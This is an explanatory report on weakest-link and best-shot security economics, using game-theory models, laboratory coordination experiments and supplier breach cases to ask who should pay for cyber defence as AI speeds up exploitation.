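# Weakest-link security economics and the unequal spread of AI-enabled cyber defence

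## What do "weakest link" and "best shot" mean in computer security?

Organisations that share networks, suppliers or software also share some of their security. In what economists call a weakest-link case, the shared outcome depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. For example, a company can spend heavily on protection and still lose data because a business partner spent little. In a best-shot case, the outcome depends on the highest effort anyone makes, so a company can spend nothing and stay safe because somebody else found and fixed a flaw in a program they both run. In a total-effort case, the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The distinction matters to policy because the same spending can do a lot of good in one case and none in another.

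Suppose a small firm runs email marketing for a large bank. The firm keeps a copy of the bank's customer list and has a login to one of the bank's systems to collect new data and send invoices. The bank can hire hundreds of security staff, but none of them works at the marketing firm. An attacker who breaks into the firm gets the customer list and may also get into the bank by using the login.

Something like the theft of the list happened in November 2026. JPMorganChase, the largest bank in the United States, announced that attackers had hit companies that provide services to it. The bank believed they had reached marketing data, possibly including some customers' names and email addresses (ABC News, *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard reported breaches at their own suppliers the same week. An extortion group posted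 what appeared to be more than 16,000 email addresses of the bank's customers, though Reuters could not verify them (Reuters in Claims Journal, *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard Say Third-Party Vendors Targeted in Cyberattack*, 2026). Payments continued as normal and no card numbers leaked, so the harm looks modest. But it fell on customers of firms that, as far as anyone has disclosed, had kept the attackers out of their own systems.

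A stolen login did far more damage at the American retailer Target in 2013. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which draws on press and expert accounts, attackers first emailed malicious software to Fazio Mechanical Services, a Pennsylvania refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. Fazio reportedly relied on a free consumer program that did not monitor for malicious software in real time. The attackers used Fazio's credentials to enter Target's network, reached the tills and took data on some 40 million payment cards. Target had firewalls, intrusion detection and a recent certificate of compliance with the card industry's security standard. But it had also ignored automated warnings and failed to isolate its most sensitive systems, so the contractor's weakness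 was only part of the cause.

### Public goods, externalities and free riding

A public good is something that people can enjoy without using it up, and that nobody can easily keep others from enjoying. National defence is the standard example, since an army that protects one house also protects the house next door. The economist Hal Varian treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Many people's work keeps the system running, and everyone who depends on it benefits, including those who did none of the work. This invites free riding, or relying on protection that others provide. If enough people do it, the group ends up with less protection than its members would willingly have paid for together.

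Free riding stems from a more general problem, the externality, which is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the example of a coal fire, which heats the owner's house and sends smell and ash to the neighbour. An insecure computer on the internet is a little like that. In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review, Anderson and Moore cite a point Varian made about antivirus software in 2000. A sensible consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk. But a typical virus of the time used the infected machine to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft, and the same consumer might not spend $20 to protect Microsoft. The marketing firm in the example above is in much the same position, because it pays for its own security in full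 while a good part of the benefit goes to the bank and the bank's customers.

To predict what a group of such decision-makers will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for everyone.

### Hirshleifer's island and Varian's walls

Until the 1980s, economists usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everybody contributed. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer argued that the sum is only one possibility. Brooks retells his main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected. Later writers added the examples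 of a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a chain bridge in which each member of a community maintains one link. In Hirshleifer's best-shot case, the opposite extreme, any one person's attempt might win a single prize of great importance to the community.

Varian applied the idea to computer systems, using city walls as an illustration. If a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, defence is a total-effort case. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, it is a weakest-link case. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot case.

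In software, one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) that makes a whole product fail. This is Anderson and Moore's example of a weakest-link case, and the contractor with a login to a retailer's network is another. Testing is closer to total effort, because different testers look in different places and more hours of searching turn up more flaws. For any one flaw in a widely used program, though, testing looks like a best-shot case, because a single capable person who finds the flaw and gets it fixed may be enough to protect every user.

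The three cases give people different reasons to contribute. Brooks reproduces a game from a textbook that Hirshleifer wrote with David Hirshleifer. Two neighbours can each build a dyke at a cost of 1, and each gains 2 if the island stays dry, which requires both dykes. If both build, each comes out 1 ahead. If only one builds, the island floods anyway and the builder loses 1. Each neighbour therefore does better by building only if the other builds too, so "both build" and "neither builds" are both equilibria. Free riding doesn't work, because the island floods unless both build. Cooperation can still fail if the neighbours lack confidence in each other. According to the textbook, two people should manage to settle on building. That is much harder to count on with several hundred organisations, because each has to trust all the rest.

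Under the best-shot rule, a single dyke keeps the whole island dry, whoever builds it. The builder comes out 1 ahead and the other neighbour 2 ahead, so each would rather wait for the other to build. If a dyke cost 3, neither would build, although one dyke would bring the pair a combined benefit of 4. Under the weakest-link rule, the island would not be worth saving at that price, because it would need two dykes, costing 6 in total. So when the parties are alike, private and common interests agree fairly well in the weakest-link case but can differ sharply in the best-shot case. Hirshleifer drew the same conclusion. He expected voluntary contributions to fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than for an ordinary public good, and further short under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival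 may depend on each person doing his duty.

Laboratory evidence supports him. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three kinds of game and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding in the weakest-link game and the most in the best-shot game. Their players moved in sequence, which makes it easier to match what others have already done, but companies can seldom see one another's security so clearly.

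The comforting result also depends heavily on the parties being alike. Brooks describes a nervous islander who wants a high dyke and a relaxed one who wants a low dyke. The nervous one has no reason to build above the relaxed one's height, because the extra height keeps out no water. Both end up with dykes lower than would be best for the two of them together. A bank and its marketing firm are much more like this pair than like two identical neighbours. Varian later showed formally how the party with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level of protection for all.

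Real systems are seldom pure examples of any case. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short note correcting a faulty diagram in the original paper, left the argument standing and added a way to describe the ground between the sum and the minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, call them x₁, x₂ and so on, and let the shared outcome be

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

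where the weights w shrink as the contributions grow. With every weight equal to 1, this is the total-effort case. With w₁ equal to 1 and all the others 0, only the smallest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link case. A bank with fifty suppliers probably sits somewhere in between, with the worst protected supplier mattering most and the next few mattering too.

Jens Grossklags and colleagues, in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, added a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker breaks into whoever has the least protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. This differs from a weakest-link case, which requires that the damage spread to others. In the weakest-target game, an organisation has no reason to worry about a careless neighbour, and may even be safer because of it.

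### Building an inner dyke

Brooks's more basic objection is that the nervous islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If the island is square and each of the two owns half, enclosing one half takes a dyke three times as long as one side of the island. The neighbour can then use the inner dyke and needs only two more side lengths, which makes five in all, whereas a dyke around the coast would take four. Building separately is wasteful but possible, and the lowest dyke no longer determines whether everyone is flooded.

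Computer networks can have inner dykes too, since a bank can limit what a supplier's login opens or cut the supplier off. Patrick Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025) that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to isolate some of them. Target's failure was partly due to the lack of such a barrier. Opet also warned that these barriers are getting harder to maintain. Older designs put a layer between outside parties and a firm's internal systems, but many online services now connect directly to email or databases, using digital tokens that stand in for a login. His example is an AI calendar assistant with permission to read a company's mail. Anyone who breaks into the assistant's maker can read that mail too. Opet speaks for a very large customer that would like its suppliers to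 spend more, so his warning calls for some caution, but the technical point is sound. Isolation also does nothing to protect data that a supplier already holds, which is what the attackers went after in November 2026.

An organisation can therefore partly choose how much its network's security depends on the weakest link. Internal barriers reduce that dependence, but they are expensive, and a bank can afford more of them than a rural hospital can.

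### The user as the weakest link

Security professionals also use "weakest link" to mean the part of a system that tends to fail. Andrew Odlyzko, in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, repeats the common saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, and that link is usually people. The usual culprit is an employee who opens a bad attachment or reuses a password. The economic term describes how the efforts of separate decision-makers combine. Both senses apply to the Target breach. Someone at Fazio presumably opened the infected email, but Fazio had also bought little protection and had less reason to buy more, because most of the loss from a break-in would fall on Target and its customers. Training may help with the employee, but it doesn't change Fazio's reasons for underspending. From here on, this report uses "weakest link" only in the economic sense.

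### Why the question became urgent in 2026

When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally issues a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. Each user then has to install it. A flaw that the maker and the defenders do not yet know of is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Users who have not installed a patch are still in danger after its release, since attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs and then target them.

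Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have changed the speed and cost of this work. They can search code for flaws cheaply, and they are also the basis of AI-enabled defence, the use of AI models to find and fix flaws, detect intrusions or respond to them. Some defenders got the strongest tools early, including the organisations that the AI company Anthropic selected for its Project Glasswing, while attackers gained from similar models. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They wrote of the change they expected from frontier models, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to patch faster and to deal with old systems that no longer receive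 updates, but many of the organisations with the oldest systems have the least money to replace them.

The central question is who should pay to raise the protection of those who have least, and how. Voluntary help, in which a firm gives money, tools, model access or labour to improve others' security, is the policy that requires the least from governments. It can work very well in a best-shot case, where one good effort protects everyone. But firms choose whom they help, and in a weakest-link case the organisation that matters most may be one that no large firm has thought of.

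Governments can instead pay subsidies, which lower the price of protection for organisations that would otherwise buy too little. They can also impose mandates, which require a minimum level of protection whether or not an organisation finds it worthwhile. A due-care standard is similar to a mandate, but it also frees a party that meets the required level from liability if an attack succeeds anyway. Shared tools are protection that someone builds or buys once and supplies to many organisations. They are often switched on by default, so a small contractor is protected without having to decide anything. Subsidies, mandates and shared tools should be judged by whether they do better than voluntary help, and in which of the three cases.

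## How much security do organisations buy when each decides alone?

An organisation acting only in its own interest buys protection until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that organisation. The amount it buys depends on what the others do, so Varian worked out how much protection each member of a group buys when all of them decide this way. His results are a baseline for judging any policy.

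### Varian's model

Each party, numbered i, chooses an effort xᵢ. Effort can mean money, staff time or anything else that makes an attack less likely to succeed, and each unit costs the party cᵢ. A rule F combines everyone's efforts into one number, which is their minimum, maximum or sum depending on the case. The function P converts that number into the probability that the shared system stays safe. If it does, party i gains vᵢ. The party's expected payoff is therefore

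P(F(x₁, x₂, …)) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Varian assumes that more effort always helps, but by less and less. Installing overdue patches, for instance, probably does more good than a tenth review of the firewall settings.

Take a party with nobody to rely on. It should add effort as long as the extra safety is worth more than the extra cost, and stop where

vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ.

P′ is how much a little more effort raises the probability of staying safe. The point at which a party stops adding effort is its target. The target depends only on the party's benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, and rises with it.

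To compare the three cases with purely illustrative numbers, let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). No effort gives no security, one unit gives a 0.63 probability of staying safe, and two units give 0.86. Five organisations share a system, and each gains 1 if the system stays safe. Four are large firms that pay c = 0.1 per unit of effort. The fifth is a small firm that pays c = 0.5, perhaps because it has no security staff and must hire a consultant for work that the large firms do in-house. A party that reaches its target gets security of 1 − c. On its own, a large firm would make 2.30 units of effort and reach 0.90, while the small firm would make 0.69 units and reach 0.50.

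### The weakest-link case

If the system is only as safe as its least protected member, a large firm that expects the small firm to stop at 0.69 units of effort gains nothing by raising its own from 0.69 to 2.30. Its best response is to match the lowest effort among the others, or to stop at its own target if that is lower. The same is true for every member, so all five make the same effort.

That common effort could be anything from 0 to 0.69. If everyone is at 0.3, no organisation gains by raising its effort alone, nor by lowering it, because 0.3 is below every organisation's target. Above 0.69, the small firm would cut back. Every level from 0 to 0.69 is therefore an equilibrium, and all five organisations prefer the highest, which Varian treats as the likely outcome. Security is then 0.50, and the organisation with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines it for everyone.

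The best result for the group, or social optimum, is the set of efforts that makes total benefits minus total costs as large as possible. One more unit of effort from each of the five costs 0.9 altogether (four times 0.1, plus 0.5) and brings a benefit to each of them. When all values are 1, the two outcomes come from very similar equations:

- each party decides alone: P′(x) = the highest unit cost
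- social optimum: P′(x) = the average unit cost

The highest unit cost in the example is 0.5 and the average is 0.18, so voluntary security is 0.50 and the optimum is 0.82.

In these equations, the gap disappears if all costs are equal, because the highest cost is then also the average cost. If each of the five organisations paid 0.18 per unit, the same average as before, each would choose 0.82 without outside help, provided it trusted the others to do the same. With most public goods, a contributor pays the whole cost of an improvement and gets only part of the benefit. In the weakest-link case, an improvement requires everyone to contribute, so each party pays its own share of the cost and receives its own share of the benefit. If the parties are identical, an improvement that is worthwhile for one is worthwhile for all of them. The loss in a weakest-link case must therefore come from differences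 between the parties or from a failure to settle on the best equilibrium.

In the five-organisation example, the difference in costs also makes it hard for the firms to agree on a better level of security. At the voluntary level of 0.50, each large firm gains 0.43 net of the cost of its effort, and the small firm gains 0.15. At the optimum, each large firm would gain 0.65, but the small firm would lose 0.04 and would do better to make no effort. Moving to the optimum would increase the group's total gain by 0.68, but the small firm would refuse unless someone compensated it or a legal rule, such as the negligence standard that Varian analyses, changed its incentives.

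A firm can also have a low benefit-cost ratio because it has little at stake. Suppose the small firm pays 0.1 per unit, like the others, but gains only 0.2 if the system stays safe. Its ratio is still 2, so voluntary security is still 0.50. But the optimum rises from 0.82 to 0.88, because protection now costs little at every firm and the large firms have as much at stake as before. The marketing firm that holds a bank's customer list probably fits this case better.

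Adding members to a weakest-link system tends to make it less reliable. The four large firms on their own would reach 0.90. When the small firm joins, security falls to 0.50, and each large firm's net benefit drops from 0.67 to 0.43. A new member can lower the group's lowest benefit-cost ratio but can never raise it. If unit costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 and members join at random, voluntary security averages 0.70 with one member, 0.57 with five and 0.51 with fifty, while the average optimum stays at 0.70. In a total-effort case, by contrast, average voluntary security rises to 0.83 with five members and 0.89 with fifty, because a larger group is more likely to include a member with low costs. Neither trend appears if all the members are identical.

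### The best-shot case

If the highest effort by any one firm protects all five, one large firm puts in 2.30 units of effort and the others put in none. Security is 0.90, whatever the small firm does. The firm that puts in the effort has a net gain of 0.67, and the other four gain 0.90 each.

That is still too little effort, because the provider counts only its own benefit. Each organisation gets a fifth of the total benefit, so the provider stops when one more unit of effort is worth 0.1 to itself, although it would be worth 0.5 to the group. At the optimum, one large firm would make 3.91 units of effort and security would be 0.98. The total-effort case gives the same figures here, but the large firms can split the work.

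| Case | Security when each decides alone | Security at the optimum | Group's net benefit when each decides alone | Group's net benefit at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.88 | 2.56 |
| Best-shot | 0.90 | 0.98 | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Total-effort | 0.90 | 0.98 | 4.27 | 4.51 |

Hirshleifer expected voluntary provision to fall further short in the best-shot case than in the weakest-link case, and he was right for identical parties. The ranking reverses when one member has much higher costs than the others. In this example, the group loses 0.68 by deciding separately in the weakest-link case, almost three times the 0.24 it loses in the best-shot case.

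Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the total-effort case and says that "obviously" only the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. This is right for total effort, unless parties tie for the highest ratio, but too strong for the best shot, as an example with two firms shows. A large firm has a unit cost of 0.1, and a mid-sized firm with a unit cost of 0.3 already provides security of 0.70 for both. Under the total-effort rule, the large firm can add 1.10 units to the mid-sized firm's effort at a cost of 0.11. This raises security to 0.90 and leaves the large firm with 0.79 after costs, up from 0.70. The mid-sized firm then cuts back until the large one provides all the effort.

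Under the best-shot rule, the large firm can't add to the mid-sized firm's effort. It has to make all 2.30 units of effort itself, which costs 0.23 and leaves it with 0.67, so it prefers to take the 0.70 it gets for free. The mid-sized firm can therefore remain the sole provider, leaving both firms with security of 0.70 even though the large one could supply 0.90 much more cheaply. This can happen whenever the second firm's unit cost is below about 0.33. In the five-organisation example, any of the four large firms could be the sole provider, but the small firm, with its unit cost of 0.5, could not, because any large firm would rather do the work than accept security of 0.50.

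Even when the party with the highest ratio does provide the best shot, it may do so because it has a great deal at stake, although another party could do the work at a lower cost. Varian makes this point about the total-effort case, but it also holds here.

The theory also can't be used to determine which of the four large firms should act. Suppose each has to choose, without consulting the others, between doing the full 2.30 units and doing nothing. If they all follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to act with a probability of about 37%. Then there is a 16% chance that nobody does the work and a 46% chance that two or more firms duplicate it. Talking to each other would prevent the duplication but might not settle who pays, since every firm would still prefer another to do the work.

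### Do real people find the best equilibrium?

The figure of 0.50 for the weakest-link case assumes that the five organisations settle on the highest possible equilibrium. In 1990 the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published an experiment that puts this in doubt. Crawford (1991) describes it in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played ten rounds of a game in which each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In each round, a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The experimenters announced the lowest effort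 after each round.

All the players had the same costs and benefits, so in theory nothing prevented them from reaching the optimum. They began with a wide range of effort levels, but within ten rounds 72% of them had fallen to the lowest level, 1. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that none of the seven groups ever achieved a minimum above 4 or kept its minimum above 1 for more than three rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% of the players immediately chose the highest level, 7, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round, so confusion doesn't explain the earlier fall. When effort cost money again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest.

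Pairs did far better. With the same payoffs and a fixed partner, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs after every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a player considers only efforts of 7 and 1. Choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less if even one of them chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore makes sense only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will do the same. With one partner, that partner need only be as likely as not to choose 7. With fifteen others who decide independently, each has to be more than 95% likely to choose 7, and with 300 others, 99.8%. A bank may trust its suppliers in general and still not be that confident in every one of them.

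Crawford calls the underlying problem strategic uncertainty, meaning that players know the rules but not what the others will do. He analyses a simplified game with two levels of effort, in which players gradually move towards the level that has been giving the higher payoff. If players meet in random pairs, high effort survives as long as more than half of them choose it. If they all play together, a single player who switches to low effort makes low effort the better choice for everyone.

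Parties do better when they can see what others have done. In the weakest-link case of Varian's model, if one party moves first and the other watches, only the best equilibrium remains, because the first mover knows that the second will match its effort up to the second's own target. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, players followed the theory closely when they moved in turn, but had only partial success when they chose at the same time by sealed bid.

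But moving in turn can reduce security in the best-shot case. If the large firm from the two-firm example moves first, it can do nothing and leave the mid-sized firm to provide 0.70. To get the highest security, Varian recommends that the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first, so that the other party can't leave the job to it.

### Can communication and repetition help?

In *When and Why?*, a survey of the experiments that followed, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) are much more hopeful. They accept the 1990 result, which several teams have reproduced with groups of 6 to 14. But they conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because so many changes to the game reduce it. Players coordinate better when effort costs less, when the best outcome pays more, when they have more rounds to experiment, when groups are smaller, and when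 they can talk.

Some of the evidence on talking is weaker than this suggests. In an experiment by Blume and Ortmann, players in eight groups of nine announced their intended choices before each of eight rounds, and everyone saw all the announcements. Devetag and Ortmann count this as a success for costless messages. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, looking at the players' earnings, point out that only one of the eight groups chose 7 in every round. Both descriptions are fair, since several other groups got part of the way. But an attacker needs only one bad round, so partial success is less reassuring in security than in a laboratory.

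It also seems to matter whether people know that everyone else has received the same message. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher had groups of eight play ten rounds and then leave written advice for the next group. The advice led later groups to the best outcome only when all the players could read it and someone also read it aloud, so that each knew the others had heard it. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit found something similar with 210 students in Auckland. Written instructions to choose the highest number were enough for groups that stayed together, provided that the experimenter also read them aloud. When the experimenters kept changing the groups' members, the message failed and only a bonus for good performance worked. Many companies replace suppliers often enough that the result for changing groups is more relevant to them.

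Weber tried building large groups by starting with pairs, which usually cooperate, and adding players one at a time, slowly enough for the cooperation to continue. Devetag and Ortmann stress that newcomers need to know the group's history. An industry association could copy this by admitting members slowly, though a bank that already has hundreds of suppliers can't easily start over with two.

Brandts and Cooper studied imaginary firms, each with a manager and four workers who had fallen into low effort. A bonus from the manager raised the workers' effort, and a large bonus worked no better than a small one. In a later experiment, messages from the manager worked better than bonuses. This suggests that the bonus served partly as a signal for everyone to try again at the same moment. These results are encouraging for cheap policies, at least where the parties are in the same position.

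All players had the same costs in the 1990 game and its close variants, which limits how far the remedies carry over. Talking, advice and slow growth can move a group to a better equilibrium. In the five-organisation example, they might raise security from 0.20 to 0.50. They can't raise it to 0.82, because at 0.50 the small firm is already making all the effort worthwhile for it. This limit doesn't depend on distrust, since the others can predict exactly what the small firm will do.

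### Protection or backups?

So far, organisations could buy only protection, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, also lets them buy self-insurance, which reduces the harm if an attack does succeed. The main example is a good backup, which helps only its owner and works no matter what anyone else has done.

In their model an attack arrives with probability p and causes a loss L. A player chooses a protection level e and a self-insurance level s, each between 0 and 1, at unit costs b and k. With starting wealth M, the player can expect to end up with

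M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − ks,

where H is the shared level of protection. In the weakest-link case, H is the lowest protection level that anyone chose.

Suppose the expected loss pL is 10, full protection costs 4 and full self-insurance costs 6. If everyone protects fully, each pays 4 and loses nothing. But if the lowest protection level is below two-thirds, each player does better to drop protection and pay 6 for backups. Anyone who does so reduces the shared protection level to zero, which gives all the others a reason to follow. Grossklags and colleagues write that in a large group "the slightest rumor" of one defection is enough to cause this. If each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of dropping out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

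A single organisation that can insure limits the cost of other people's carelessness to 6, compared with an expected loss of 10. For the group, insuring is worse than protection, which would have cost each member only 4. Insurance also works only against some kinds of harm. A backup can restore files that an attacker has encrypted or deleted. It would let the marketing firm restore its customer list within hours, but it would not remove the thieves' copy.

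Self-insurance matters less in the best-shot case. Unless protection is extremely expensive, the best plan is for one player to protect fully while nobody else buys anything. With the costs above, this is also an equilibrium, because the provider pays 4, which is less than insuring or accepting the loss would cost, and the others pay nothing. Grossklags and colleagues say that no equilibrium with protection exists, because the players would swing between all protecting and all waiting for somebody else, but this is true only if everyone has to behave alike. The players do lack a way to choose the provider. The paper concludes, as Hirshleifer's theory would suggest, that among identical players central direction would help most in the best-shot case.

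In the total-effort case, each player receives only a fraction of the benefit of its own protection. If the expected loss is 10 and protection costs 4, a player in a group of two will invest in protection because its own effort saves it 5. In a group of three, that effort saves it only 3.3, so it will not invest. A central planner would have everyone invest in both groups.

In the weakest-target game, the attacker goes after only the least protected player. Each player wants to be slightly better protected than the worst-protected one, so no fixed set of choices is stable. In equilibrium the players choose at random, and in most versions they spend more on protection than would be best for the group. They also insure less as the group grows, because each has a better chance of escaping attack. With the same costs as before, a player in a pair insures 40% of the time and a player in a group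 of fifty about 1% of the time. A planner who could direct everyone would leave one machine unprotected as a decoy, pay for its backups, and have the rest buy just enough protection to look like harder targets.

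## How far does one organisation's weak security endanger others?

In a pure weakest-link case, a successful attack on any member harms all of them, but real break-ins spread less reliably. An intruder at a bank's marketing firm may never find the login to the bank's system, or may sell it to somebody who never uses it. The danger that one organisation poses to another depends partly on how often attacks spread and partly on whom attackers choose. Economists have modelled both, but measuring the resulting damage requires data, and most of the good data come from banking and health care.

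### Two neighbours and an attack that may spread

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) begins with an airline that can screen the bags it checks in itself but may also load a bag from a connecting flight that another airline never screened. In the two-party version of the paper's model, each party either pays c for protection or goes without. An unprotected party suffers a direct attack with probability p and loses L. Protection stops all direct attacks but not an attack that arrives through the neighbour, which happens with probability q if the neighbour is unprotected. In a computer network, q can be larger than p because an intruder may pass through a supplier without harming it.

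If the neighbour invests, protection saves a party pL, so investing pays when c < pL. If the neighbour doesn't invest, protection helps only when no attack comes through the neighbour, so investing pays only when c < pL(1 − q).

Suppose p = 0.2, L = 100, q = 0.4 and c = 15. Each party can expect these costs:

| | Neighbour invests | Neighbour doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 15 | 55 |
| Don't invest | 20 | 52 |

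The 52 is the sum of 20 for the direct attack and 32 for an attack through the neighbour (an 80% chance of having escaped the direct attack, times 0.4, times 100). Each party prefers to match the other's choice, so both investing and neither investing are equilibria. Investing costs each party 15, while neither investing costs each an expected 52.

If investing costs less than 12, each party invests regardless of what the other does. Between 12 and 20, either both invest or neither does, and a believable promise from one side would be enough to get both to invest. Between 20 and 52, neither invests even if it is certain that the other will, although both would be better off if both did. Promises don't help in that range because each party would gain by breaking its own. The parties will invest only under an enforceable contract, a subsidy or a mandate.

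The careless neighbour reduces the value of protection only because a party can suffer the loss just once. This holds for a bomb on an aircraft but less so for most computer crime, since a firm that has two break-ins in a year may well pay for both. If it paid for both in full, protection would save it 20 whatever the neighbour did, and both parties would invest at a cost of 15. Stolen data are closer to the airline case, because a customer list that is already public can't leak again.

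The incentive shrinks further as more neighbours fail to invest. If k neighbours don't invest and each can pass on an attack independently, protection is worth pL(1 − q)^k. In the example, that comes to 12 with one neighbour, 7.2 with two and 1.6 with five. Kunreuther and Heal show that in some situations the incentive approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

The same arithmetic can also lead a whole group to invest. Take ten organisations with the same costs as before, but let q be only 0.05. If nobody else invests, protection is worth 12.6 to each of them, which is less than the 15 it costs, so nobody starts. If four commit to investing, each of the other six has only five neighbours that haven't invested, so protection is worth 15.5 to them and all six invest. Three would not have been enough. This effect is called tipping. In a second paper, *Interdependent Security*,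 Heal and Kunreuther describe the smallest group that can cause it and find that persuading this group is also the cheapest way to move everyone to the better equilibrium. The help could be temporary, because once all ten have invested, protection is worth 20 to each and the original four have no reason to stop.

However, tipping depends on attacks spreading in both directions. An attack on the marketing firm endangers the bank, but an attack on the bank seldom reaches the marketing firm. Investing therefore saves the firm about pL whether or not the bank invests, so the bank's excellent security gives the firm no added reason to improve its own. The theory thus gives more reason to expect tipping among airlines that exchange bags than between a large company and its small suppliers.

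### When the attacker chooses where to strike

Kunreuther and Heal treat attacks rather like bad weather, with probabilities that stay the same whatever anyone does. Real attackers look for an easy way in. One way to model this is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel first studied in 1921. Two players divide limited budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a weakest-link version in which a defender with budget X has to hold all n entry points to a system, while an attacker with budget Y needs only one. In equilibrium, the probability that the system stays safe is

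- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY
- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY.

A defender with ten times the attacker's budget has a 75% chance of staying safe if there are five entry points, but only a 25% chance if there are twenty. Closing ten of the twenty would raise the chance to 50%, as would doubling the defender's budget instead.

Both players act at random to avoid being predictable. The defender puts the same randomly chosen amount on each of the n entry points, while the attacker picks one point and commits everything to it. The defender must therefore spend n units to raise protection by one unit everywhere, and the attacker needs only one more unit to match it. The defender does exactly as well as it would in an ordinary Blotto game against an opponent with n times the money.

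The Blotto version gives a more worrying result than Varian's model when a network grows. In Varian's model, a new member identical to the rest does no harm, because it brings its own effort. In the Blotto version, each new entry point has to be defended from the same budget and gives the attacker another option. The Blotto version applies to a company that connects a new supplier to its network without spending more on security.

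In Paarporn and Marden's model, the defender is a single organisation that can move money freely among its entry points, and its budget has to balance only on average. Five separate firms with the same total budget can't move money from the best protected to the worst, so they can't count on the 0.75.

A defender also has to guess which attack is easiest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender that faces 25 possible attacks and knows only roughly what each would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack still open, or gives up if that one is unprofitable. After an attack, the defender can fix the flaw it exploited before the next round.

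If the defender knows the costs exactly, it blocks the eleven cheapest attacks and suffers none. With moderate uncertainty, a defender that must choose all its defences in advance blocks twelve attacks and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. One that can add defences later blocks only nine at first and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but it gets a better return on its security spending (53% against 31%) because it spends less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. With high uncertainty, the defender that must choose in advance buys no defences, while the one that can add them later starts with seven.

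An organisation that leaves known holes open may be acting sensibly, since closing them can shift attacks elsewhere. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to cloning cards for use at foreign cash machines and to buying things remotely, where nobody checked the PIN. Losses from remote purchases rose much further than the banks had forecast.

But Böhme and Moore point out that the return in this model counts only the defender's own losses. If the marketing firm waits to see which attacks succeed, the bank's customers bear most of the resulting losses. From their point of view the firm has waited too long, even if the timing was right for the firm itself.

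### Why most weak targets escape

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the fact that most internet users come to no harm in a given year. If attackers always found the weakest link, nearly everyone with a poor password would have lost money by now. The paper's explanation is that a criminal who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average. A criminal who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

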